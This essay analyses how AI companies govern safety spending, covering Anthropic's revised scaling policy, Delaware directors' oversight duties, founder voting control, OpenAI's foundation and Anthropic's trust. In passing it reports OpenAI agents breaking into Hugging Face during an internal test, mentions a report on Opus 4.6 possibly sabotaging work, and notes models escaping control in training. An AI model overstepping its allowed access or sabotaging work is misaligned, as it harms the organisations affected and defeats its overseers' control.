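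Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a danger threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one.

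These dates are consistent with Anthropic's argument about incentives, but also with a company changing a limit it was about to exceed. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, even though the old policy required one only once a model crossed the threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once rebuked a sceptic, insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Hubinger later replied that he had said only that the policy drew clear lines, never that the lines would not change.

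Some of these critics didn't think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted to hold the company accountable for making the promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. He said the new commitments still had some weight because they offered more transparency that outsiders could verify.

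How much Anthropic gave up depends on how one reads the old escape clause. In the second version, the clause applied when a competitor went ahead first, so that Anthropic would add only a little to the risk. As thezvi points out, Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first, unless others have committed to hold back. This is a substantial change even if the old promise was never absolute. Williams and Freund were less worried than many others about the loss of the promise, partly because the clause had always made it conditional and partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

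### Roadmaps in place of commitments

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but it does not treat them as firm commitments. By 2 April, it had met two of the goals by completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve safeguards and launching several "moonshot" security research projects. Outsiders can tell from this that the projects exist, but not how many researchers work on them.

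Other goals are harder to check. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have "world-class" internal red-teaming, in which staff attack its systems to find weaknesses, and to be "moving towards" monitoring all of its internal AI development. For the most serious risks, it recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate. thezvi objects that Anthropic would presumably judge the strength of its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough.

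Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, and they think this would be fairly cheap. A promise to keep at least 50 full-time researchers on the security projects throughout 2027, for example, would specify an amount, a recipient and a period. Anthropic would still need to define who counts as a researcher and let someone outside the company check that it kept the promise.

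### Vague promises and revised ones

A precise promise can achieve a lot before the company revises it. Anthropic developed stronger safeguards under its old policy and kept them when it dropped the commitment to pause. Eleven other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks since 2023, according to Williams and Freund, and even thezvi credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. OpenAI's pledge has produced less. The Superalignment team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. The two companies differ in many other ways, so the wording of their promises can explain only part of the difference in results.

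Outsiders also learn more from a precise promise. When OpenAI says it is upholding its pledge, it could be giving superintelligence alignment 20 percent of its compute or less than 1 percent. When Anthropic revised its policy, anyone could see what had changed and when, and critics could argue about specific sentences. Such a revision most hurts people who relied on the promise, for example by taking a job at the company. But people can rely on a vague promise too, and they may never find out they misunderstood it.

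A company can do more for safety than it has promised. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by about six weeks, although its policy no longer contained a commitment to pause. In April, thezvi had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether six weeks is long enough to meet that condition, and the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic will slow down again.

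Criticising only the companies that revise precise promises risks teaching the others to make pledges like OpenAI's. But if nobody objects to revisions, companies can abandon precise promises without consequence. A partial solution may be for each promise to include the procedure for changing it. thezvi says he would take the word "commitment" more seriously if a company could change its commitments only through a slower and clearer procedure. For instance, a company could promise to announce any weakening of its policy at least six months before the change takes effect. Under such a rule, Anthropic's commitment to pause would have stayed in force until late August 2026, giving employees, investors and lawmakers six months to respond.

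## What the law expects of a board and what a board can do

Executives who weaken a safety promise or move chips away from safety research answer to the company's board of directors, which can reverse the decision or replace the people who made it. The law gives directors a great deal of freedom in overseeing these decisions. Directors who study the safety budget carefully and then approve a tiny one have almost certainly met their legal duties, though they may have breached them if they never discuss safety at all.

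### The duty of oversight

Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large US companies are registered. Shareholders can sue a Delaware company's directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. They rarely win by arguing that a decision was bad, because under the business judgment rule courts defer to directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in the matter and acted in good faith. Directors can also do damage by paying no attention, and the duty of oversight covers such failures.

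In 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, set out directors' duty of oversight in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had made improper payments to doctors. According to the National Law Review, directors must set up a reporting system or controls and monitor them, so that the board addresses signs of possible misconduct ("red flags").

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The directors won, because the bank had a reasonable reporting system even though some employees hadn't followed it. Under the test the court adopted, directors breach the duty if they either

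- utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or
- set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so don't learn of problems that need their attention.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job. The court classed this as disloyalty, which is more serious than carelessness. A Delaware company can exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

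Directors seldom fail the first part of the test, but the board of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, may have done so. In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the company. It recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the directors go ahead. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, according to the law firm Willkie (2019), and that food safety problems had become steadily more serious with no record that the board ever discussed them, according to Mondaq.

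Blue Bell's directors cited the company's compliance with food regulations. The court answered that nominal compliance did not imply that the company had a system to monitor food safety "at the board level", as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). By the same reasoning, an AI company's published risk reports don't show that its directors monitor safety unless the directors receive and discuss that information. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty isn't limited to listed companies.

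In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied both parts of the test to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't regularly discuss safety, and ignored the warning from the first crash. The court let the claims against the directors proceed.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company. Shareholders accused the head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring complaints of sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Officers must address red flags in their own area or report them upward, and they can't ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department. At an AI company, the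 duty could apply to a head of research who hides alarming test results from the board.

About five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because the shareholders hadn't pleaded facts that suggested bad faith, according to JD Supra. The rulings against Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors and the McDonald's officer also came at an early stage, when a court assumes the shareholders' allegations are true. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court recognised that such claims are hard to plead and even harder to prove, Willkie reports.

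### When a small safety budget is a breach

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has 600 units of research compute, is planning next year's budget. The head of safety asks for 30 units. The chief executive proposes 6, or 1 percent, because a rival is about to release a better model. The directors read both proposals, ask which tests the company would have to drop, and approve 6. If the company's model later helps someone cause a disaster, shareholders who sue the directors will probably lose, because the directors had a source of information about safety, used it and made a choice. Even a terrible choice isn't bad faith unless the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

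A court could rule differently if the company had never put safety on the board's agenda and the directors had never asked about it. Their position would then resemble that of Blue Bell's board. The directors might be liable even if executives had given safety 60 units without telling them, although shareholders would find it harder to show that the directors' neglect had caused harm.

Directors could also breach the duty by ignoring a warning. Suppose the head of safety reports in March and again in June that the team has skipped tests required by the company's own safety framework because it has too few chips. If the directors read both reports and do nothing, shareholders can point to two red flags. Skipping the tests may also be illegal. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation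 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

In these cases, it matters a great deal whether the company broke the law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in the bank's subprime mortgage investments, because it was unwilling to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. A company can take many serious AI risks without breaking any law, and a judge could compare those risks to either Citigroup's bad investments or Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream. The Blue Bell comparison seems closer when outsiders could die, but Blue Bell also had to comply with food safety laws.

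The duty therefore gives directors a reason to ask for information about safety, but little reason to increase the budget. A board could probably satisfy the duty by discussing a serious quarterly report and keeping a record of the discussion. That record may be useful to outsiders, since shareholders with credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect board minutes before they sue.

### How public benefit corporations differ

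Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only if doing so serves that goal. They can still approve a large safety budget, but only if they believe it will eventually benefit shareholders.

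The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of these companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute assigns no weights to the three. A director's decision about the balance satisfies their duties if it is "both informed and disinterested" and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A safety share of either 1 percent or 30 percent could meet that standard.

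This protects directors even when they transfer control of the company. Directors of an ordinary corporation who do so generally have to seek the best price they can reasonably get, but in July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to put price above everything else. The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to students and was running short of cash. Shareholders sued after a committee of independent directors accepted new financing from two of the company's lenders, which would raise those lenders' holding of its common stock from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent.

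The court dismissed the claims because the shareholders conceded that the directors were independent and challenged only their search for a better financial offer. It left open whether judges should look more closely at the balance in some cases. The law firm Weil says there is still little case law on these directors' duties, so a court could rule unexpectedly in a dispute about an AI company's safety budget.

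The ruling makes it easier for Anthropic's board to defend a decision such as the six-week delay announced in November 2026, but it gives no similar help to someone who thinks the board spends too little on safety. Under the statute, directors owe members of the public no duty based on their interest in the company's public benefit. A person harmed by a model might sue the company on other grounds, but can't sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission.

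Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 percent of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need only $2 million in shares if that is less than 2 percent. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, that was about 18,000 shares, which a pension fund or a wealthy critic could easily afford. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2 percent, which is worth billions of dollars in a company that could raise $122 billion in one funding round.

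Those shareholders would still face two obstacles. Under the statute, owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock could count as disinterested when voting on whether to delay a launch. And if the directors have no conflict, failing to balance the interests properly isn't disloyalty unless the company's charter says so. If the company has exempted its directors from damages for carelessness, they would therefore usually pay nothing.

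None of this seems to excuse a board that ignores safety altogether. The statute protects informed decisions, and directors who never considered safety haven't made one. Shareholders could presumably still bring an ordinary oversight claim, which isn't subject to the 2 percent rule.

A public benefit corporation must also give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. A board could choose safety's share of research compute as one of its standards, and would then have to report facts about it, but it could also choose the number of safety papers published. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

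### A board's instruments

Directors have several ways to find out about safety spending and change it.

| Instrument | What directors can do with it | What it can tell them about safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the budget | Reject or amend the yearly plan | The planned amount, if safety has its own line |
| Appointing, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Tie the job or the pay to safety goals | Little, unless the goals include amounts |
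| Risk committee | Question executives at length and ask for reports | Whether resources match the tests and safeguards the company has promised |
| Internal audit | Have the company's own auditors inspect its records | Whether teams received the chips and staff in the plan |
| Direct reports from safety staff | Meet safety leaders without their managers | Which requests executives refused |

Budget approval is probably the least informative of these at an AI company. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, so its directors may never see an amount for safety unless they ask for one. OpenAI's research leaders rank about 300 projects every month or two, so a yearly plan can be out of date before the next board meeting. Suppose the board approves 30 units for safety in January and executives lend 12 of them to a training run from March to August. Safety then averages 24 units over the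 year. Directors who look only at the plan in January and the allocation in December will see 30 units both times. An internal auditor with access to the monthly usage records would find the shortfall.

Dismissing the chief executive is the board's strongest power, but directors can't easily use it to settle a dispute over chips. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a staff revolt brought him back within days. Directors can adjust pay more often and with less disruption. For example, they could withhold part of a bonus if a safety team received less than its planned compute, but this would also give the executive a reason to relabel other work as safety.

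### What directors don't get to hear

All these instruments depend on information that comes mostly from the executives the directors oversee. Directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. The chief executive decides how the company allocates its compute and normally has a large say in what goes into the board papers.

Information can be lost at each level of reporting without anyone lying. A safety team that needs 30 units of compute may ask for 20 because it expects a refusal. The head of research approves 12 and tells the chief executive that safety has what it needs for the next launch. The board then reads that safety is "fully resourced", though the team has 12 of the 30 units it needs. The directors could discover the problem by asking what the team would do with twice the compute, or by asking for a list of both refused and approved requests.

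The law partly allows for this dependence. According to the headnotes to the McDonald's decision, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring timely information to the board. Directors may rely on those officers in good faith unless the directors have reason to suspect a problem. This is reasonable because directors can't check everything. But it means that an executive who hides a shortage of chips may be liable while the directors, the only people who could have overruled the executive, are not.

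OpenAI's Superalignment team had an unusually direct connection to the board until November 2023 because Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead the team, was also a director. The team's shortage of compute reportedly got worse after he left the board, but a better explanation may be that he lost his influence inside the company at about the same time. Other directors who knew only about the public pledge of 20 percent of compute would have had little reason to ask whether the team was receiving it.

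Direct reports also depend on whether staff feel safe making them. Stelling and colleagues write that under the version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promised a way to report that officer's own conduct to one or more directors. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework didn't include a promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

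### How safety frameworks describe oversight

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, published their study in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 25 percent if it gave limited information, 50 percent if it covered the criterion moderately well, and up to 100 percent if its treatment was exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

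Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The governance results show that the frontier developers had written down little about independent oversight.

| Company | All governance criteria | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
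| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |

Eight of the twelve frameworks didn't describe a dedicated executive risk officer, so the median score for having one was 0 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them. The difference matters if the same person also helps lead research.

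Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25 percent for a board risk committee. OpenAI's framework describes a board safety committee that can reverse executives' decisions, and Naver's gives the board or its risk committee the final decision. Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that also covers such a committee, so more companies may create one.

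A company that combined the best governance provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 75 percent. That is 55 points above the median, a wider gap than in any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt much of this from banking or aviation, whereas good methods may not exist yet for some other problems, such as measuring the risk from a new model.

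These scores measure what companies have written, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company can have excellent auditors and score 0 percent because its framework doesn't mention them, and this may well be the case at Meta. A company can also break its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. A 90 percent score for a board committee doesn't show that the committee has ever increased a safety budget or refused a launch.

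Changes in the documents are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that reviewed safety questions, while the next version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible. Anthropic's scores come from version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

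### Founders who control the vote

A board can stand up to a chief executive only if the chief executive can't replace the directors. At the parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, founders hold shares with extra votes, so their voting power can far exceed their share of the company's value.

Elon Musk has the most secure position of these founders. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that Musk held about 94 percent of the Class B shares and roughly 85 percent of all votes before the listing. In its *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, SpaceX said that Class B shareholders would elect a majority of the board. Musk could also control the election of the remaining directors as long as he held most of the combined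 votes.

SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk as chief executive or chairman either, because only a vote of the Class B shareholders can do that. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School said this is "not common" (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Usually, a controlling founder can replace the board, but the board still has the formal power to remove the chief executive. Musk once said that at Tesla he wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

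Nasdaq also treats SpaceX as a "controlled company", so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It does need a fully independent audit committee (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). That committee may be the best place to ask how much the company spends on AI safety. Dastin and colleagues list goals for Musk's pay that include a market value of up to $7.5 trillion and a colony of a million people on Mars.

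Shareholders can do little about this in court. SpaceX is registered in Texas, so the Delaware cases don't bind its directors. Its rules block lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of the stock, and require arbitration in place of class actions. SpaceX sought a $1.75 trillion valuation in its listing, which would make a 3 percent stake worth $52.5 billion. The investors' association CII (2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice in the company's governance.

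Meta is also a controlled company, because its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes. Most of its directors are independent, although Nasdaq doesn't require this of controlled companies. These directors can question Zuckerberg about safety spending and bring in outside advice, but if they try to overrule him, he can vote them off the board at the next election.

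Alphabet separates the roles of controlling shareholder and chief executive more than Meta or SpaceX does. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have extra votes and sit on the board, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. The board could therefore dismiss him without removing a controlling shareholder, if the founders agreed. The board is more likely to have trouble giving AI safety enough attention. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so its directors had no excuse for overlooking food safety, and the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic are in much the same position with AI. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, and Google DeepMind's safety budget could easily be too small a part of the whole for them to notice.

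Voting control can also protect safety spending, because a founder who has it can delay a model for six months without worrying that impatient shareholders will elect a new board. Independent directors are less able to stop such a founder from being too cautious or from taking too much risk. A SpaceX director who thinks the safety budget is too small can ask for the figures, record an objection in the minutes and resign publicly, but can't increase the budget without Musk's support.

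## OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep control away from shareholders who mainly want a return. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints every director of the company, and one of its committees can stop a model's release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, although the founders have a say over the decisive seat. Neither body has a stated power to set the safety budget, so each has to influence it through releases or through the directors it picks.

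### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Until 2025, the board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the for-profit company that built and sold its models. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote on that board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Sam Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

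The directors' decision to dismiss Altman lasted less than a week. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff's letter. Altman came back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

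The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no way to run the company without him. OpenAI needed its researchers, who were ready to leave, and its compute, which came from Microsoft. The board might have done better if it had chosen a successor the staff accepted, or had been willing to publish detailed reasons for the dismissal. Even so, any board that tries to overrule a popular chief executive on safety will face the same difficulty, whatever powers its charter gives it.

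Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". They didn't trust Altman to lead a safe OpenAI, but he is still there, and the directors who cared about safety are gone, along with leading researchers who shared their concerns. Fried doesn't say the directors were wrong to act. His argument is hard to test, because some of those researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders had in 2020.

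People still disagree about how much safety had to do with the dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the decision for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or security hadn't led to the dismissal. Two months later, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, responded by citing the law firm's conclusion.

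In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that directors had found that safety approvals for features of GPT-4 were incomplete. In a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought and lost before a jury in May 2026, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the law firm. Directors can lose confidence in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety checks without concluding that any product is unsafe.

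If The New Yorker is right, the directors had trouble checking approvals, which are among the easier things to check because each one leaves a record that a director can ask to see. A safety team's computing power is harder to check because it changes from month to month and nobody has to sign for the total. Directors who couldn't rely on what they heard about approvals were poorly placed to find out whether a team was getting its share of the promised 20 percent.

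### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the shares. It controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove every director, which doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change, since both states supervise charities and the non-profit was giving up part of a very valuable business. In return, it accepted conditions. The most important for safety were that

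- the Foundation would keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors
- on questions of safety and security, those directors would consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' returns
- the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards and halt a release
- OpenAI would warn the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The condition about shareholders' returns goes further than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which tells directors to balance several interests. It could greatly affect the safety budget, because directors cannot reject a larger share of compute for safety on the grounds that it would lower profits, unless they treat the share as an ordinary decision about allocating chips rather than a question of safety. A director who prefers a small safety budget could also argue that faster capability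 research might serve OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

Fried has two objections to the new arrangement. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were, so they could again do investors serious harm. He also said that Altman selected the current board, which suggests that it won't use its freedom against him. Fried expects the present directors to do nothing "crazy", but he thinks that a governance arrangement has to work for decades and that their successors may be less congenial.

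Gioino reports that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation can therefore correct the company's directors only if most of these people are willing to overrule themselves. One argument for the overlap is that people who attend the company's board meetings know far more about its models than a separate group of charity directors would. But as the overlap grows, the Foundation provides less oversight beyond what an ordinary company board would.

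Critics have also noted that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this makes little difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. He is more worried that those requirements will change. He wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to list shares at a reasonable price. The listing has been postponed, so it may be some time before OpenAI finds out whether its structure lowers the price investors will pay.

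### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after the company dissolved its Superalignment team. Altman was one of its first members. He left that September, when the board made the committee independent of management and put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, in charge. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Under the agreement with California, he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

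The committee can halt a release even when the model meets the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. It can also require particular safeguards, which gives it some indirect influence over spending. Suppose the company with 600 units of research compute has given 18 to dangerous-capability tests, and the committee refuses to approve its next model without further tests that need 6 more. The chief executive can find the 6 units or postpone the launch. Since the model is valuable, he will probably find them quickly.

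The same committee would have much less influence over the 12 units that go to alignment research. No particular launch depends on a three-year project to understand how models form goals, so refusing a launch is a clumsy way to get more chips for it. If executives know that the committee checks tests and safeguards, they have a reason to move chips to those from long-term research. A committee with a veto could therefore increase the total safety budget while shrinking the long-term research that customers never see.

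A power over releases may also come too late, because a company can use a new model for its own research, or lose control of it during training, months before it plans to sell the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee may review how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but its clearest power is to halt a release, which wouldn't have prevented that break-in.

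OpenAI's decisions in 2026 don't show how much influence the committee has. Altman and his research leaders could have ordered the training pause and the shift of compute to safety without any pressure from the committee, because it insisted in private, or because they wanted to avoid an objection. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for delays until a model had certain safeguards, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so.

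### How the trust elects directors

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start to work alongside a for-profit company, whereas OpenAI had to fit investors into an existing charity. Fried told Gioino that nobody ever thought OpenAI's arrangement was the best possible one, while Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted".

The trust's power comes from a special class of shares called Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees use these shares to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The increases depended on time and on how much money the company had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The shares pay nothing and the trustees can't sell them, so the trustees don't gain or lose money when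 Anthropic's value changes.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Anthropic, they advise the board and the company's leaders. They don't run the business and can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they exercise power through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's trust held its promised board majority for less than six weeks. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May. By the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston's count, that left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders.

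The seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explained that the company's charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control. There is no sign that the trustees minded. They could have filled the seat, and loops thought they should "really get on" with it.

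### The seventh seat

Anthropic changed its arrangements for the stock market listing in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its shares into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
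| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | None |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters and the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | None |

Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority of them directs all of its 50.1 percent of shareholder votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, even if the other three and every public investor oppose them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Musk alone holds this kind of power. Amodei needs the support of three other founders to win a vote, though he may usually have it because the seven have worked together for so long.

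The trust's four out of seven seats would still give it nominal control of the board, but it can't fill the fourth seat alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates the seventh, who cannot be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee.

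If the trust's three directors want to double research compute for safety from 30 units to 60, and the three directors elected with the founders' votes want no change, the seventh director decides. The trust nominates candidates for that seat, but the nominating committee must agree, so neither side can choose an ally alone. They will probably settle on someone acceptable to both. Such a director might back the founders on most questions and the trust when the danger seems serious. That could be a sensible way to run a company, but it means the trust controls the board only with the help of someone the founders accepted.

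Anthropic's nominating committee can include a founder because the trust elects most of the company's directors. This makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, a status SpaceX and Meta also have. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The committee can block the trust's choice for the seventh seat.

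The founders' power lasts until most of them have left, when Class F ends. The board then splits into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which makes it slower for outsiders to take over the board. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic for the foreseeable future and that the trust will run it after enough of them leave. If AI develops as quickly as Anthropic expects, many of the most important safety decisions will come while the founders are still in charge.

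### How to get round the trust

The trust's strength depends on the rules for changing it, and outsiders could read few of those rules until the listing. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trustees. The charter allowed Anthropic to convert Class T shares into ordinary ones, but only with the trust's consent. Yet Gioino reports that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors, so the procedure was presumably in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic hadn't published. An unpublished voting agreement might also have limited whom the trust could appoint.

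Fried thinks investors' power to terminate the trust, which he calls a "kill switch", is the best part of the design. He bases this on what happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021, these directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven US states sold a total of almost $1 billion in Unilever holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months.

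The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022, Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. It later separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the group. In a paper with Idan Reiter, Fried uses "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people appointed to guard a company's mission will both harm its investors and defeat the mission. He thinks Anthropic's trustees would avoid this because they "don't want to be thrown out" and would retreat if investors strongly objected.

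This is a good argument from an investor's point of view, and a reason for concern from the public's. Trustees who back down when investors object strongly are least likely to insist on safety when it costs the company the most. They could still usefully push the company a little further than it would otherwise go, for example by asking for another month of testing. But a trust that prevails only when little money is at stake wouldn't have much effect on a decision to move a fifth of the company's compute.

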